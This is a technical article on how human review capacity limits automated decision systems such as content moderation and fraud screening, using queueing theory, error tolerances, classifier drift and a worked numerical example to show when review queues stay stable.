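# Human review capacity as a limit on automated decision systems: queue stability and error tolerances when error rates change

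## The parts of the system: classifier, threshold and review queue

Many organisations use software and people together to make decisions in bulk. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories such as "fraud" and "legitimate". It decides the clear cases immediately, and the doubtful or dangerous ones go to a queue for human review. Social platforms moderate posts this way, and banks screen payments and account applications. There are few reviewers relative to the number of cases. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023, when it had about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

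Reviewers can finish only so many cases an hour, and how many they receive depends on how far the organisation trusts the classifier. If the classifier becomes less reliable, the organisation has to send more cases to the same reviewers to keep overall errors at the same level. Past some point the reviewers cannot keep up, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to calculate that point.

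### One case from arrival to verdict

On a social platform, the classifier gives each post a risk score, s, between 0 and 1. A higher score means a higher expected loss if the software decides the case alone, not that the post looks more harmful. A blatant scam can have a low risk score because the classifier can remove it with hardly any chance of a mistake. Lykouris and Weng describe the usual practice in moderation as two cut-offs on expected harm: software removes posts above the upper one, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. A single cut-off on risk, with posts above it going to people, has much the same effect.

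That cut-off is the escalation threshold, T. If s is below T, the system automates the case, so the classifier's verdict stands and the organisation bears the consequences of any error. If s is at or above T, the system escalates the case and the post joins the review queue. Scoring takes a fraction of a second, much less time than review, so the system effectively routes each post on arrival.

The post then waits for a reviewer, and the effect of the delay depends on the application. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the classifier's provisional verdict applies in the meantime, so a harmful post may stay up and collect views until a reviewer takes it down. In fraud screening, a bank may hold the payment, so an honest customer may have to wait. When a reviewer becomes free and decides the case, the decision also shows whether the classifier would have been right. Nobody checks the automated cases,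 so the organisation has correct answers only for the cases it escalated, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

The same score can go with more harmful errors at some times than at others, and most of the difficulty comes from this variation. For example, when fraudsters change tactics or a kind of post appears that was not in the classifier's training data, a score of 0.3 can go with more harmful errors than it did last week. The classifier's condition at a given moment is called its reliability state, θ, and a change for the worse is called drift.

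### A worked example

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, simulate a small moderation system with numbers simple enough to check by hand. Ten cases arrive each minute. Their risk scores follow a Beta(2,5) distribution, a lopsided hump with its mean at 2/7, or about 0.29, and a thin tail of high scores. The share of cases at or above a threshold T then has an exact formula:

P(s ≥ T) = (1 − T)⁵ (1 + 5T)

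An automated case with score s has an expected error cost, in units of money, of 50s² in the normal state and 100s² in drift. A case scoring 0.2 costs 2 on average in the normal state and 4 in drift, while one scoring 0.6 costs 18 in the normal state and 36 in drift. If the system automated every case, the average cost per case would be about 5.4 in the normal state and 10.7 in drift.

The system spends 20% of its time in drift, because normal spells last 20 minutes on average and drift spells last five. Five minutes is very short, since Wang and Rachev themselves put the lag between noticing drift and deploying a repaired model at hours to weeks. The 20% share is enough for calculating long-run averages, but calculations that depend on how long a drift spell lasts need more care.

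Five reviewers each finish 1.2 cases a minute, or about 50 seconds a case. Review capacity, written mμ for m reviewers who each work at rate μ, is therefore 6.0 cases a minute. (Wang and Rachev print 7.5, an arithmetic error.) Each review costs 2, and each case costs another 0.5 for every minute it is in the queue or under review. The reviewers make no mistakes.

### Load and waiting

Utilisation, ρ, is the rate at which work arrives at the reviewers divided by the rate at which they can complete it. The five reviewers can complete 6 cases a minute, so utilisation is 50% if 3 cases a minute reach them and 90% if 5.4 do. A queue is stable when its length does not grow without limit, which requires average demand to be strictly below capacity, or ρ < 1 (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026, *Queue & AI*). At ρ = 1 the queue still grows, because reviewers have no spare capacity to make up the time they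 lose when random lulls leave them idle.

Even in a stable queue, people wait because cases arrive in clumps and some take far longer than others. For a single reviewer, Bartolucci and Vivo give the mean wait as the product of the mean review length, a factor for how much review lengths vary, and ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation. The last factor rises steeply, from 1 at 50% utilisation to 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Near full load, the wait grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ), so halving the spare capacity about doubles the wait. The variability factor is 1 when review lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long) and one half when every review takes the same time. A few very long cases can push it well above 1.

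Several reviewers who share one queue do much better than one reviewer with a separate queue, because a case waits only if all of them are busy. The standard formula for this, Erlang C, appears in *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building oversight rules into AI agents. The mean wait is the probability that all reviewers are busy, divided by the spare capacity. At 90% utilisation in the worked example that is 0.76 divided by 0.6 cases a minute, or about 1.27 minutes. The formula assumes random arrivals and exponential review lengths, and it gives these figures:

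| Utilisation | Cases a minute reaching the five | Mean wait, five sharing a queue | Mean wait, one reviewer alone at the same utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 3 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 80% | 4.8 | 28 seconds | 3 min 20 s |
| 90% | 5.4 | 1 min 16 s | 7 min 30 s |
| 95% | 5.7 | 2 min 56 s | 15 min 50 s |
| 99% | 5.94 | 16 min 15 s | 82 min 30 s |

Sharing a queue makes waits much shorter, but they still rise steeply as the load grows. Increasing arrivals from 5.4 to 5.94 cases a minute adds 10% to the work and makes the wait almost 13 times as long.

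The wait can also be too long in a stable queue. *SARC* compares the mean wait with the reversibility window, the time in which someone can still undo an action without greater loss. If a harmful post does most of its damage in the first ten minutes, a team at 99% utilisation has a stable queue but reviews the average post too late.

Under Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each spends there. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) illustrates this with a wine cellar that holds about 160 bottles and whose owner buys about eight a month. The average bottle stays for 160/8 = 20 months, which the owner can calculate without recording when she drank each one. In the review queue at 90% utilisation, 5.4 cases a minute times an average wait of 1.27 minutes gives about 7 cases waiting on average. A manager who sees an average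 of 54 cases waiting at the same arrival rate can infer an average wait of ten minutes without timestamps.

### An arrival rate that the operator sets

Most of this mathematics was developed for telephone systems, and call centres are still its best-known application, which Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum review in *Telephone Call Centers*. In the basic call-centre problem, the manager takes the volume of calls as given and chooses the number of staff. Callers hang up when they lose patience, which relieves an overloaded centre a little, but flagged posts do not leave the review queue on their own.

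The bigger difference is that the organisation's own rule determines how fast cases arrive at the review queue. In the worked example, the arrival rate is 10 × P(s ≥ T) cases a minute, and the organisation sets T. With T at 0.30, 4.2 cases a minute reach the reviewers, utilisation is 70% and the mean wait is 13 seconds. At 0.25, the rate is 5.3 cases a minute and the mean wait is a little over a minute. Lowering T by another 0.05, to 0.20, raises the rate to 6.55 cases a minute, which is more than the team can finish, and the backlog grows by about 33 cases an hour for as long as the setting stays there. *SARC* concludes that nobody can sensibly choose an escalation rule without considering the staffing behind it.

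Drift alone adds no work for reviewers in this example, because the scores keep the same distribution and a fixed T sends the same number of cases to review. Errors among the automated cases double, but an organisation that monitors only its queue could miss the change. Reviewers get more work when the operator responds by lowering T, which an operator with a limit on errors must do.

The system can always keep the queue stable by automating every case, which leaves the queue empty whatever the classifier's errors cost. If it escalates everything, 10 cases a minute enter a queue with a review capacity of 6.0, so the backlog grows by 4 a minute. After an eight-hour shift, 1,920 cases are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait more than five hours. The problem is hard because of the error tolerance, ε, the largest expected cost of automated errors that the organisation accepts. Wang and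 Rachev prove a condition for when some policy can keep the queue stable and stay within ε.

### What a review costs

For most of its history, research on when a machine should hand a case to a person left out the review queue. Lykouris and Weng trace this research back to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, in which a classifier can abstain for a fixed penalty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", which also accounts for the person's accuracy. If a doctor is even worse than the model at spotting a rare kind of melanoma, the model should keep those cases despite its low confidence. The total penalty for deferring a case therefore included the person's expected error, but the penalty for the handover itself stayed constant. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) lets the handover penalty vary by case, so that a long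 file could carry a higher penalty than a short one, but the penalty does not depend on how many other cases are waiting.

A fixed price per review is reasonable if the organisation buys reviews one at a time from an outside supplier with plenty of staff. With a fixed team, it can send reviewers more cases than they can finish. Suppose the system in the worked example escalates every case whose expected error cost is at least the review fee of 2. In the normal state that means 50s² ≥ 2, so T = 0.20, and 6.55 cases a minute go to reviewers who can finish 6.0. In drift the same rule gives T = 0.14 and nearly 8 cases a minute. The queue grows in both states, even though each escalation looks worth its fee.

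One remedy is to limit the total amount of human review. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) gives the planner a total budget of human effort to divide among cases. Wang and Rachev wrongly list it among papers that set a fixed price per review. On eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the error rate was about 5.5% for doctors, about 4% for the algorithm alone, and about 3.5% when the cases were divided well between them.

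In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) split a fraud-screening system's cases into batches, such as a day's work, and limit how many cases each analyst can take from each batch. A solver then assigns every case to the classifier or to one analyst so as to minimise expected error cost. The researchers argue that a constant deferral cost set during training cannot account for analysts working different schedules and taking days off. In tests on synthetic bank-account applications with nine simulated analysts, their method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The rival methods also had to respect the limits, so this figure measures the benefit of better assignment within a limit and is little evidence of the value of having one.

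In the worked example, a batch cap over an eight-hour shift would allow 2,880 reviews among 4,800 arrivals, so the riskiest 60% of cases would go to human reviewers. In principle, no backlog passes to the next shift. But the cap ignores when cases arrive within the shift, so it is the same whether 2,880 cases are spread evenly over the day or all arrive in the last hour.

A queueing model does include time, and in it the main cost of a review is the delay it causes for other cases. Suppose 30 cases are waiting and 5.4 more join each minute. The team reviews 6 a minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 0.6 cases a minute and takes about 50 minutes to clear. About 270 more cases arrive in that time. One additional escalation takes ten seconds of the whole team's time, so each of those 270 cases waits about ten seconds longer. This adds up to 45 minutes of delay, which costs 22.5 at the example's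 rate of 0.5 a minute. The added case's own five-minute wait costs another 2.5. The review fee is only 2, though it is nearly the whole cost when reviewers are idle.

Wang and Rachev call this expected future cost of one more case in the queue the shadow price of capacity, and they use it to derive a threshold that changes with the backlog. Lykouris and Weng use a simpler stand-in, the number of similar posts already waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) compared a rule that accounts for the queue with one that ignores it, using 50,000 medical exam questions that a language model could answer or pass to a simulated expert. The queue-aware rule had no advantage when the expert finished each question before the next one came, but when questions piled up, it was the only one of the two that kept costs close to those of the best possible policy.

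## How an error tolerance fixes a minimum amount of human review

An error tolerance limits how many cases the classifier can decide alone, and every other case needs a reviewer. In each reliability state there is a highest escalation threshold that keeps the organisation within its tolerance. The share of cases at or above that threshold is the least it has to review. Wang and Rachev define this maximum permissible threshold as

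T̄(θ) = the largest τ for which E[1(S < τ) · c(S, θ)] ≤ ε

Here S is the risk score of a randomly chosen arriving case, and c(S, θ) is the expected cost of automating it in reliability state θ. The term 1(S < τ) equals 1 if the system automates the case and 0 if a person reviews it. The left-hand side is therefore the expected cost of automated errors averaged over all arrivals, with each reviewed case counted as zero. It rises with τ, because a higher threshold automates more cases, and T̄ is the point where it reaches ε. If λ cases arrive each minute, the mandatory workload is

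λ_min(θ) = λ · P(S ≥ T̄(θ))

### The minimum in the worked example

The Beta(2,5) risk scores have density 30s(1 − s)⁴, and automating a case costs ks² on average, with k = 50 in the normal state and k = 100 in drift. Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to τ gives the expected cost per arriving case:

30k (τ⁴/4 − 4τ⁵/5 + τ⁶ − 4τ⁷/7 + τ⁸/8)

Suppose the organisation accepts ε = 0.5 units of money per case, or 5 units a minute at ten arrivals a minute. In the normal state the formula gives 0.497 at τ = 0.234 and 0.504 at τ = 0.235, so T̄ is about 0.234. The share of cases above T̄ is (1 − 0.2344)⁵ (1 + 5 × 0.2344) = 0.571, so the mandatory workload is 5.71 cases a minute. The five reviewers can finish 6.0 cases a minute, so they run at 95% utilisation and the average case waits about three minutes.

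In the drift state, T̄ falls to 0.189 and the mandatory workload rises to 6.83 cases a minute, more than the reviewers can finish. Whether they can catch up afterwards depends on what share of time the system spends in each state.

Error costs double during drift, but the review workload rises by only 20%. If the organisation kept its threshold at 0.234, automated errors would cost 1.0 per arriving case, so it has to cut that cost by 0.5. Cases scoring between 0.189 and 0.234 now cost between 3.6 and 5.5 each if automated, and sending these cases, which are 11% of arrivals, to review is enough.

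Each further reduction in ε requires more reviews than the last one of the same size. Cutting ε from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the normal workload from 5.71 to 6.10, which exceeds review capacity. At ε = 0.1 the workload is 7.9, and at zero the organisation has to review everything. A small reduction in ε adds reviews at a rate of λ/c(T̄, θ), because each extra review removes the expected cost of a case at the threshold, and that cost shrinks as the threshold falls. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove the same diminishing returns for any system that reviews the cases with the largest expected savings first.

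### Why the lowest-risk cases should be automated first

No rule can keep the average error cost within ε with fewer reviews than a threshold policy, as long as the scores rank cases correctly by expected cost and every review takes the same time on average. Wang and Rachev prove that a threshold policy gives the lowest total cost, but their proof does not establish this result because they define the tolerance itself through a threshold.

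Suppose a system reviews a case with an expected loss from error of 1 and automates another with an expected loss of 4. Swapping them keeps the number of reviews the same and lowers the expected loss from automated cases by 3, which leaves room within the error tolerance to automate some other case. The system can keep swapping until every automated case has a lower expected loss than every reviewed one, so that a threshold on expected loss determines which cases it reviews.

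To prove this in general, let B be the set of cases below T̄, whose total expected cost just reaches the tolerance, and let A be any other set the system could automate within the tolerance. Every case in A but not in B has an expected cost of at least c(T̄), and every case in B but not in A has a lower one. If A held more cases than B, its total expected cost would exceed B's, and therefore the tolerance. So no set within the tolerance is larger than B.

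This argument is familiar from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the most sensitive test for a given rate of false alarms. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, prove a version in which automating some cases is worth more than automating others. The best rule then ranks cases by expected risk divided by the reward for automating them. If the reward is the reviewer time saved, a case that takes ten minutes to review can be automated at a higher expected risk than one that takes thirty seconds.

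*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways to set the problem: a fixed cost per review, a cap on the average error of automated cases, and a fixed share of cases to automate. All three lead to a threshold on expected risk and differ only in where that threshold falls. An error tolerance therefore implies a cost per review. With ε = 0.5, the organisation in the example behaves as if each review cost 2.75 in the normal state and 3.57 in drift, because those are the expected error costs at the two thresholds. The paper also covers ties. If a classifier gives only ten distinct scores, many cases may fall exactly on the threshold, and the best rule automates a random fraction of them.

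### Per arriving case or per automated case

Wang and Rachev's formula and worked example limit the expected error cost averaged over all arriving cases, including those that people review. Their text, however, describes the tolerance as a limit on the expected error cost "for automated items", which most readers would take to mean an average over the automated cases only.

Both measures are in use. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the average error over automated cases "selective risk" and the average error over all cases "generalized risk". Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by the share of cases automated. It is smaller than selective risk unless the system automates every case, so the same numerical limit is stricter when applied to selective risk.

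Applying ε = 0.5 in both ways to the worked example gives:

| Tolerance of 0.5 applies to | State | T̄ | Share automated | Average cost per automated case | Mandatory reviews a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each arriving case | Normal | 0.234 | 43% | 1.17 | 5.71 |
| Each arriving case | Drift | 0.189 | 32% | 1.58 | 6.83 |
| Each automated case | Normal | 0.148 | 22% | 0.50 | 7.81 |
| Each automated case | Drift | 0.103 | 12% | 0.50 | 8.80 |

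If the tolerance is measured per automated case, the normal state alone requires 7.81 reviews a minute, but the team can finish only 6.0. The organisation would need seven reviewers in the normal state and eight to keep up during drift. Whether the system is feasible can therefore depend on how a policy document words the tolerance.

Bai and Jin recommend the average over all cases when there is a fixed budget for total losses, and the average over automated cases when only low-risk cases should be automated. A platform that sets money aside for compensation would use the first. A hospital that tells patients how reliable an automated result is would use the second, because each patient wants to know the error rate among results like theirs. The table shows how much the two averages can differ. The organisation meets its tolerance per arriving case in both states, but the average loss per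 automated decision is 35% higher in drift.

The per-arrival version also permits more total loss when extra cases arrive, even if people review all of the extra cases. Suppose two more cases arrive each minute, both so risky that people always review them. The total permitted loss rises from 5 to 6 a minute, so the organisation can automate riskier cases among the original ten. Under a limit per automated case, the two extra cases would only add to the review queue.

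Recent papers often set error limits per automated case, as *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) does for fraud screening and *LEC* (2025) does for answers from language models. *LEC* rewrites this ratio as a sum in which each automated case adds its error minus the tolerance, and the expected total must not be above zero. Cases safer than the tolerance can therefore offset riskier ones, which is why the normal-state threshold of 0.148 lets through cases with an expected cost of up to 1.1, although the tolerance is 0.5.

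A limit on errors per automated case is harder to guarantee when the system automates few cases. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the expected total of errors is too high by β per arriving case, the average over automated cases can exceed its limit by β divided by the share of cases automated. Under drift that share is 12%, so an excess of 0.01 per arriving case becomes about 0.08 per automated case.

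### What a better classifier changes

The risk–coverage curve is the usual way to describe a classifier that can pass cases to people. It plots the average error among automated cases against coverage, the share of cases that are automated. In the normal state of the worked example, the average error is 0.24 at 11% coverage, 0.87 at 34%, 1.79 at 58% and 5.36 at 100%. The mandatory workload consists of the cases left for people when coverage times average error equals the tolerance ε.

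If the scores carried no information, the curve would be flat at 5.36. To stay within its tolerance, the organisation could then automate only 9% of cases and would have to review 9.07 a minute. The ranking saves 3.36 reviews a minute, nearly the output of three reviewers.

A classifier can improve by making fewer costly errors or by ranking its errors better. If the expected cost halved at every score, T̄ would rise to about 0.296 and the mandatory workload would fall by 25%, from 5.71 to 4.29 cases a minute.

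*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) is mainly about how well classifiers rank cases. It compares them with a perfect ordering, which would let a classifier that is right 90% of the time automate 90% of cases without error. Real classifiers fall short partly because some cases are ambiguous, the model is too weak, and confident errors are mixed in with correct answers. In tests of three neural networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, averaging five separately trained copies of a network closed more of the gap to the perfect ordering than any other method tested. Temperature scaling, a common way to make a model's stated confidence match its actual accuracy, left the gap largely unchanged.

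Rescaling the scores without reordering them cannot reduce the mandatory workload, because the same cases remain the safest. But the organisation still needs calibration, the matching of scores to real error rates, because it needs accurate error costs to find T̄. If the true cost at each score is twice the organisation's estimate, it will set the threshold at 0.234 instead of the correct 0.189 and exceed its tolerance.

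Ranking errors better on average does not guarantee lower costs either. Yu and colleagues tested this on a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. A missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. The researchers trained a separate model to predict the classifier's errors. Given a random error and a random correct prediction, this model ranked the error higher 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the classifier's own confidence. But the system that used this model cost 0.567 a day and reviewed 44% of days, while a simple cut-off on confidence cost 0.416 a day and reviewed 31%.

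The researchers' explanation is that missed days are so harmful that the system has to identify error probabilities near 1%, and they had only 1,195 days of data from which to estimate them. The ranking matters most near the threshold, and an average over all pairs of cases can hide a poor ranking there.

### Approving at one end and blocking at the other

Fraud screening, like content moderation, often uses two cut-offs. A bank approves payments with a low probability of fraud, blocks those with a high probability and sends the rest to analysts. The same analysis applies if the risk score measures the expected cost of approving or blocking the payment, whichever is lower.

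Let p be the probability of fraud. Approving the payment has an expected cost of p times the loss from a missed fraud, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the loss from turning away an honest customer. The smaller of these is low when p is near 0 or 1 and highest in between, so a single threshold on risk corresponds to two thresholds on p.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that the review band is centred on p = 0.5 when the two kinds of error have equal costs. Unequal costs shift the band. With the river costs of 100, 3 and 1 and a reviewer who makes no mistakes, Yu and colleagues' rule automates a "safe" verdict only when p is below 0.01, but automates a "warn" verdict whenever p is above 0.667.

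The amount of review then depends on how many cases fall in the band. Muric and Minton applied their method to a system that matches database records, where nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1. Reviewing under 3% of pairs gave an estimated F1 score (a combined measure of false matches and missed ones) above 0.985. They had no correct answers for these pairs, so they assumed that the system's probabilities were accurate. If the system was overconfident, the estimate is too high. The worked example needs review of 57% of cases because its most common scores are around 0.2, where automating a case costs 2 on average, four times the tolerance.

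Some organisations set a separate error limit at each end of the score range. In Deng's fraud system, one limit covers the share of approved payments that are fraudulent, and another covers the share of blocked payments that are legitimate. Each limit determines how far the threshold at that end can move towards the middle, and analysts review every payment between the two thresholds. Compared with a single limit that allows the same total cost, separate limits can increase the workload and never reduce it, because the bank cannot use spare tolerance at one end to automate more at the other. They may still be worthwhile if regulators treat the two errors differently.

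Deng's results also show review work that λ_min leaves out. In a test with simulated audits on the public fraud dataset IEEE-CIS, the system automated 84.4% of events and left 15.6% for analysts. The total review workload was 24.1%, because analysts also had to check a random sample of the automated events to establish that the error limits still held.

### When the share of bad cases changes

A system can keep its overall error rate on target while the errors move to the cases that matter most. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, using records of lung cancer patients. They trained a model to predict death within two years on 420 patients, 59.8% of whom had died. They then applied it without retraining to 123 patients from another collection, 28 of whom (22.8%) had died.

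The system used conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible outcomes and adjusts a threshold so that the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. It released a patient without review only if survival was the only outcome in the set, and a person reviewed the rest. The researchers randomly split the 123 patients into 31 for correcting the scores to the new death rate, 31 for setting the threshold and 61 for testing, and repeated this 200 times.

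The correction reduced the share of patients sent to review from 100% to 42.5%, and the share of sets that contained the true outcome went from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the corrected system released, on average, 39% of the patients who went on to die, even though the correction was a clear success by the first two measures.

The error rate also depends on which patients are counted. The released deaths were about 9% of all patients, about 15% of released patients and 39% of patients who died. A 90% guarantee over all patients limits only the first of these percentages. Li and colleagues show that if a share π of patients die, it ensures only that the sets include death for at least 1 − 0.1/π of them. That minimum is 83% at the first collection's death rate, 56% at the second's, and zero once deaths fall to 10% of patients. A fixed overall tolerance therefore allows the system to miss a larger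 share of bad cases as they become rarer.

Setting a separate threshold for patients who died cut the share of them that the system released to 1.7%, but 95.6% of all patients then went to review. The review rate was so high partly because the method needs at least nine deaths to set such a threshold at the 90% level, and a group of 31 patients contained only about seven on average. With 61 patients, the system released 6.6% of those who died and still sent 85% of all patients to review.

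The collection is small and the results varied widely between splits, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to other hospitals. The correction made almost no difference with a second model, based on features of the scans. The system released about 41% of the patients who died, whether or not the correction was applied. Poor ranking probably explains much of the remaining workload. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the first model assigned the higher risk to the one who died only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the ranking is that weak, the system can release few patients without exceeding a strict limit on missed deaths.

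## The capacity boundary: when stability and the tolerance can both hold

The five reviewers in the worked example can handle the mandatory workload in the normal state but not in drift, so whether they keep up in the long run depends on the average over both states. Wang and Rachev call this average the required capacity. If π_θ is the share of time that the system spends in reliability state θ, then

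Λ_req = Σ π_θ λ_min(θ)

With 80% of the time in the normal state and 20% in drift, the average is 0.8 × 5.713 + 0.2 × 6.826, or about 5.94 cases a minute.

Wang and Rachev's Theorem 4 compares Λ_req with review capacity, mμ. If Λ_req is below mμ, some policy keeps the expected queue length finite without automating any case that scores above T̄(θ). If Λ_req is above mμ, every policy either automates some cases above T̄(θ) or lets the queue grow past any fixed length with probability approaching 1. The capacity boundary is the set of conditions where Λ_req equals mμ. The example has a review capacity of 6.0, so it is on the feasible side by about 1%.

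### Below the boundary

Wang and Rachev prove the feasible half with a simple policy that keeps the threshold at T̄(θ) regardless of the backlog. This policy meets the tolerance by construction, so they only need to prove that the queue is stable. When all five reviewers are busy, the queue shrinks by 0.287 cases a minute in the normal state and grows by 0.826 in drift. The time-weighted average change is 0.8 × (−0.287) + 0.2 × 0.826, or about −0.064 cases a minute. A long queue therefore shrinks on average, but a backlog of 30 cases would take about eight hours to clear.

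For the last step, Wang and Rachev refer only to standard results. Georgiou and Wade (2014) prove a suitable one in *Non-homogeneous random walks on a semi-infinite strip*, for a queue whose rates depend on a background state, such as the condition of a server. If the average change in a long queue's length, weighted by the time spent in each state, is negative, the queue keeps returning to empty in finite expected time. If it is positive, the queue length tends to infinity. Neely (2010), in *Stability and Capacity Regions for Discrete Time Queueing Networks*, adds that a finite average backlog is achievable whenever arrival rates are strictly inside the feasible region.

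Only averages enter the condition, so clumped arrivals and a few very long reviews do not move the boundary.

### Above the boundary

A policy that never automates a case scoring above T̄(θ) has to send at least the mandatory cases to the reviewers. Neely starts from the inequality that a queue's backlog is never less than its starting backlog plus all the work that has arrived, minus all the work its servers could have done without a break. Over a long period, arrivals average at least Λ_req a minute and possible reviews average mμ, so the backlog grows at an average rate of at least the difference.

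At a tolerance of ε = 0.4, Λ_req is 6.31 and the backlog grows by at least 0.31 cases a minute, or about 18 an hour. The only way to stop this growth is to automate that many cases above the permitted threshold. Wang and Rachev's proof assumes that the policy has a long-run average escalation rate, which a policy that keeps changing may not have. Neely's inequality doesn't need this assumption because it only requires counting the mandatory cases.

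The proof covers only policies that respect the threshold T̄(θ). The swapping argument for thresholds shows that no set of cases with expected cost within ε is larger than the set below T̄(θ), so no other policy within the tolerance can need fewer reviews.

If arrivals keep growing, any fixed team eventually crosses the boundary. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have very serious consequences, includes a similar result for a review queue with a cap on admissions. In that queue, if demand grows at a compound rate, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of demand admitted to review falls towards zero at the same rate. A tolerance per arriving case prevents that fall because it requires review of 57% of cases in the normal state and 68% in drift at any volume. The team in the example crosses the boundary at 10.11 arrivals a minute, which would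 happen in the second month if arrivals grew by 1% a month from their present level of 10.

### Exactly on the boundary

The theorem does not cover the case where Λ_req equals mμ. The textbook *Analysis of structured Markov processes* (2017) works out the simplest version, which has a single reviewer. If cases arrive at rate λ and the reviewer completes them at a faster rate μ, a busy period (the time from the first case until the reviewer is next idle) lasts 1/(μ − λ) on average. When λ = μ, the reviewer is still certain to become idle eventually, but the expected time until then is infinite, which mathematicians call null recurrence.

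*Non-homogeneous random walks on a half strip with generalized Lamperti drifts* (Lo and Wade, 2015) covers the case that applies here, where the queue grows in some states and shrinks in others but the weighted average change is zero. The queue is again null recurrent if the rates stop depending on its length once it is long.

A null recurrent queue fails both of Wang and Rachev's tests. It has no finite expected length, and although it empties from time to time, the probability that it exceeds any given number of cases approaches 1. The boundary itself is therefore infeasible.

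The backlog grows more slowly at the boundary than beyond it. Georgiou and Wade show that when arrivals match capacity in every state, the typical queue length grows with the square root of time, so it doubles when the elapsed time quadruples. In the example, this gives an average backlog of roughly 65 cases after eight hours and 130 after 32. Neely notes that a queue whose arrivals exactly equal capacity is stable under the weakest definition, which only requires the backlog divided by elapsed time to tend to zero. That definition is of little use to a manager, because the average wait still has no upper limit.

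### How close the example is

Wang and Rachev's arithmetic error, which puts review capacity at 7.5 cases a minute instead of 6.0, does not affect the theorem, but it changes the answer for a wide range of tolerances:

| Tolerance (ε) | Mandatory workload, normal | Mandatory workload, drift | Required capacity | As a share of 6.0 | As a share of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.71 | 6.83 | 5.94 | 99% | 79% |
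| 0.4 | 6.10 | 7.13 | 6.31 | 105% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 7.13 | 7.90 | 7.28 | 121% | 97% |

With the correct capacity, the strictest feasible tolerance is about 0.48. With the printed capacity of 7.5, it would be about 0.17. A manager who used the printed capacity and chose a tolerance of 0.4 would expect the reviewers to be busy 84% of the time, but the backlog would reach nearly 150 cases by the end of an eight-hour shift and keep growing.

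At ε = 0.5 the system is feasible under both figures, but the printed one overstates the margin. The true spare capacity is 0.064 cases a minute, while the printed figure of 7.5 implies 1.56, about 24 times as much. If the average review took 51 seconds instead of 50, capacity would fall to 5.88 cases a minute and the system would be infeasible. The same would happen if drift spells averaged seven minutes instead of five, because the system would then spend 26% of its time in drift.

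Waits would also be long. They would average about 16 minutes at a constant arrival rate of 5.94 cases a minute, and swings between normal and drift periods would make them longer.

### A limit for every state or for the long run

Wang and Rachev apply the tolerance separately in each reliability state, so automated errors may cost at most 0.5 per arriving case in drift as well as in the normal state. An organisation that cares about its total losses over a year might only require the long-run average to stay within ε:

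Σ π_θ E[1(S < T_θ) · c(S, θ)] ≤ ε

It can then choose the thresholds T_θ jointly to minimise the average amount of review. A Lagrange multiplier, η, turns this into a problem without a constraint by putting a price on error cost. The organisation minimises

Σ π_θ P(S ≥ T_θ) + η (Σ π_θ E[1(S < T_θ) · c(S, θ)] − ε)

Raising T_θ slightly moves the cases at the threshold from review to automation. If f is the density of the risk scores, the share of cases reviewed falls at the rate π_θ f(T_θ), and the average error cost rises at the rate π_θ f(T_θ) c(T_θ, θ). At the minimum, the two effects cancel:

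−π_θ f(T_θ) + η π_θ f(T_θ) c(T_θ, θ) = 0, and therefore c(T_θ, θ) = 1/η

The time share and the density drop out, so the expected error cost at the threshold is the same in every state. The best policy is to escalate every case whose expected error cost is at least 1/η, whatever the state. People therefore review every case in a state where all the costs are above that cutoff, and none in a state where all are below it.

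In the example, both states share a cutoff, so 50T² in the normal state equals 100T² in drift, and the normal threshold is √2 times the drift threshold. The long-run limit of 0.5 gives a cutoff of 2.88, with T at about 0.24 in the normal state and 0.17 in drift. The workload is 5.58 cases a minute in the normal state and 7.29 in drift, and Λ_req is 5.92.

The improvement comes from moving reviews to where they prevent more loss. Under separate limits, the least risky case that people review has an expected loss from error of 2.75 in the normal state and 3.57 in drift. Moving one review from the normal state to drift therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.8. Under the common cutoff, reviews move in this way until moving another would no longer reduce the loss. Automated errors then cause a loss of 0.54 per arriving case in the normal state and 0.35 in drift, so customers who arrive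 during drift are better protected than under the separate limits.

But a long-run limit does not guarantee this. An organisation could also meet the limit with an average error cost of 0.375 in the normal state and 1.0 in drift. An organisation that has promised every customer a certain standard, or has to answer to a regulator for each bad week, needs the limit to hold in each state.

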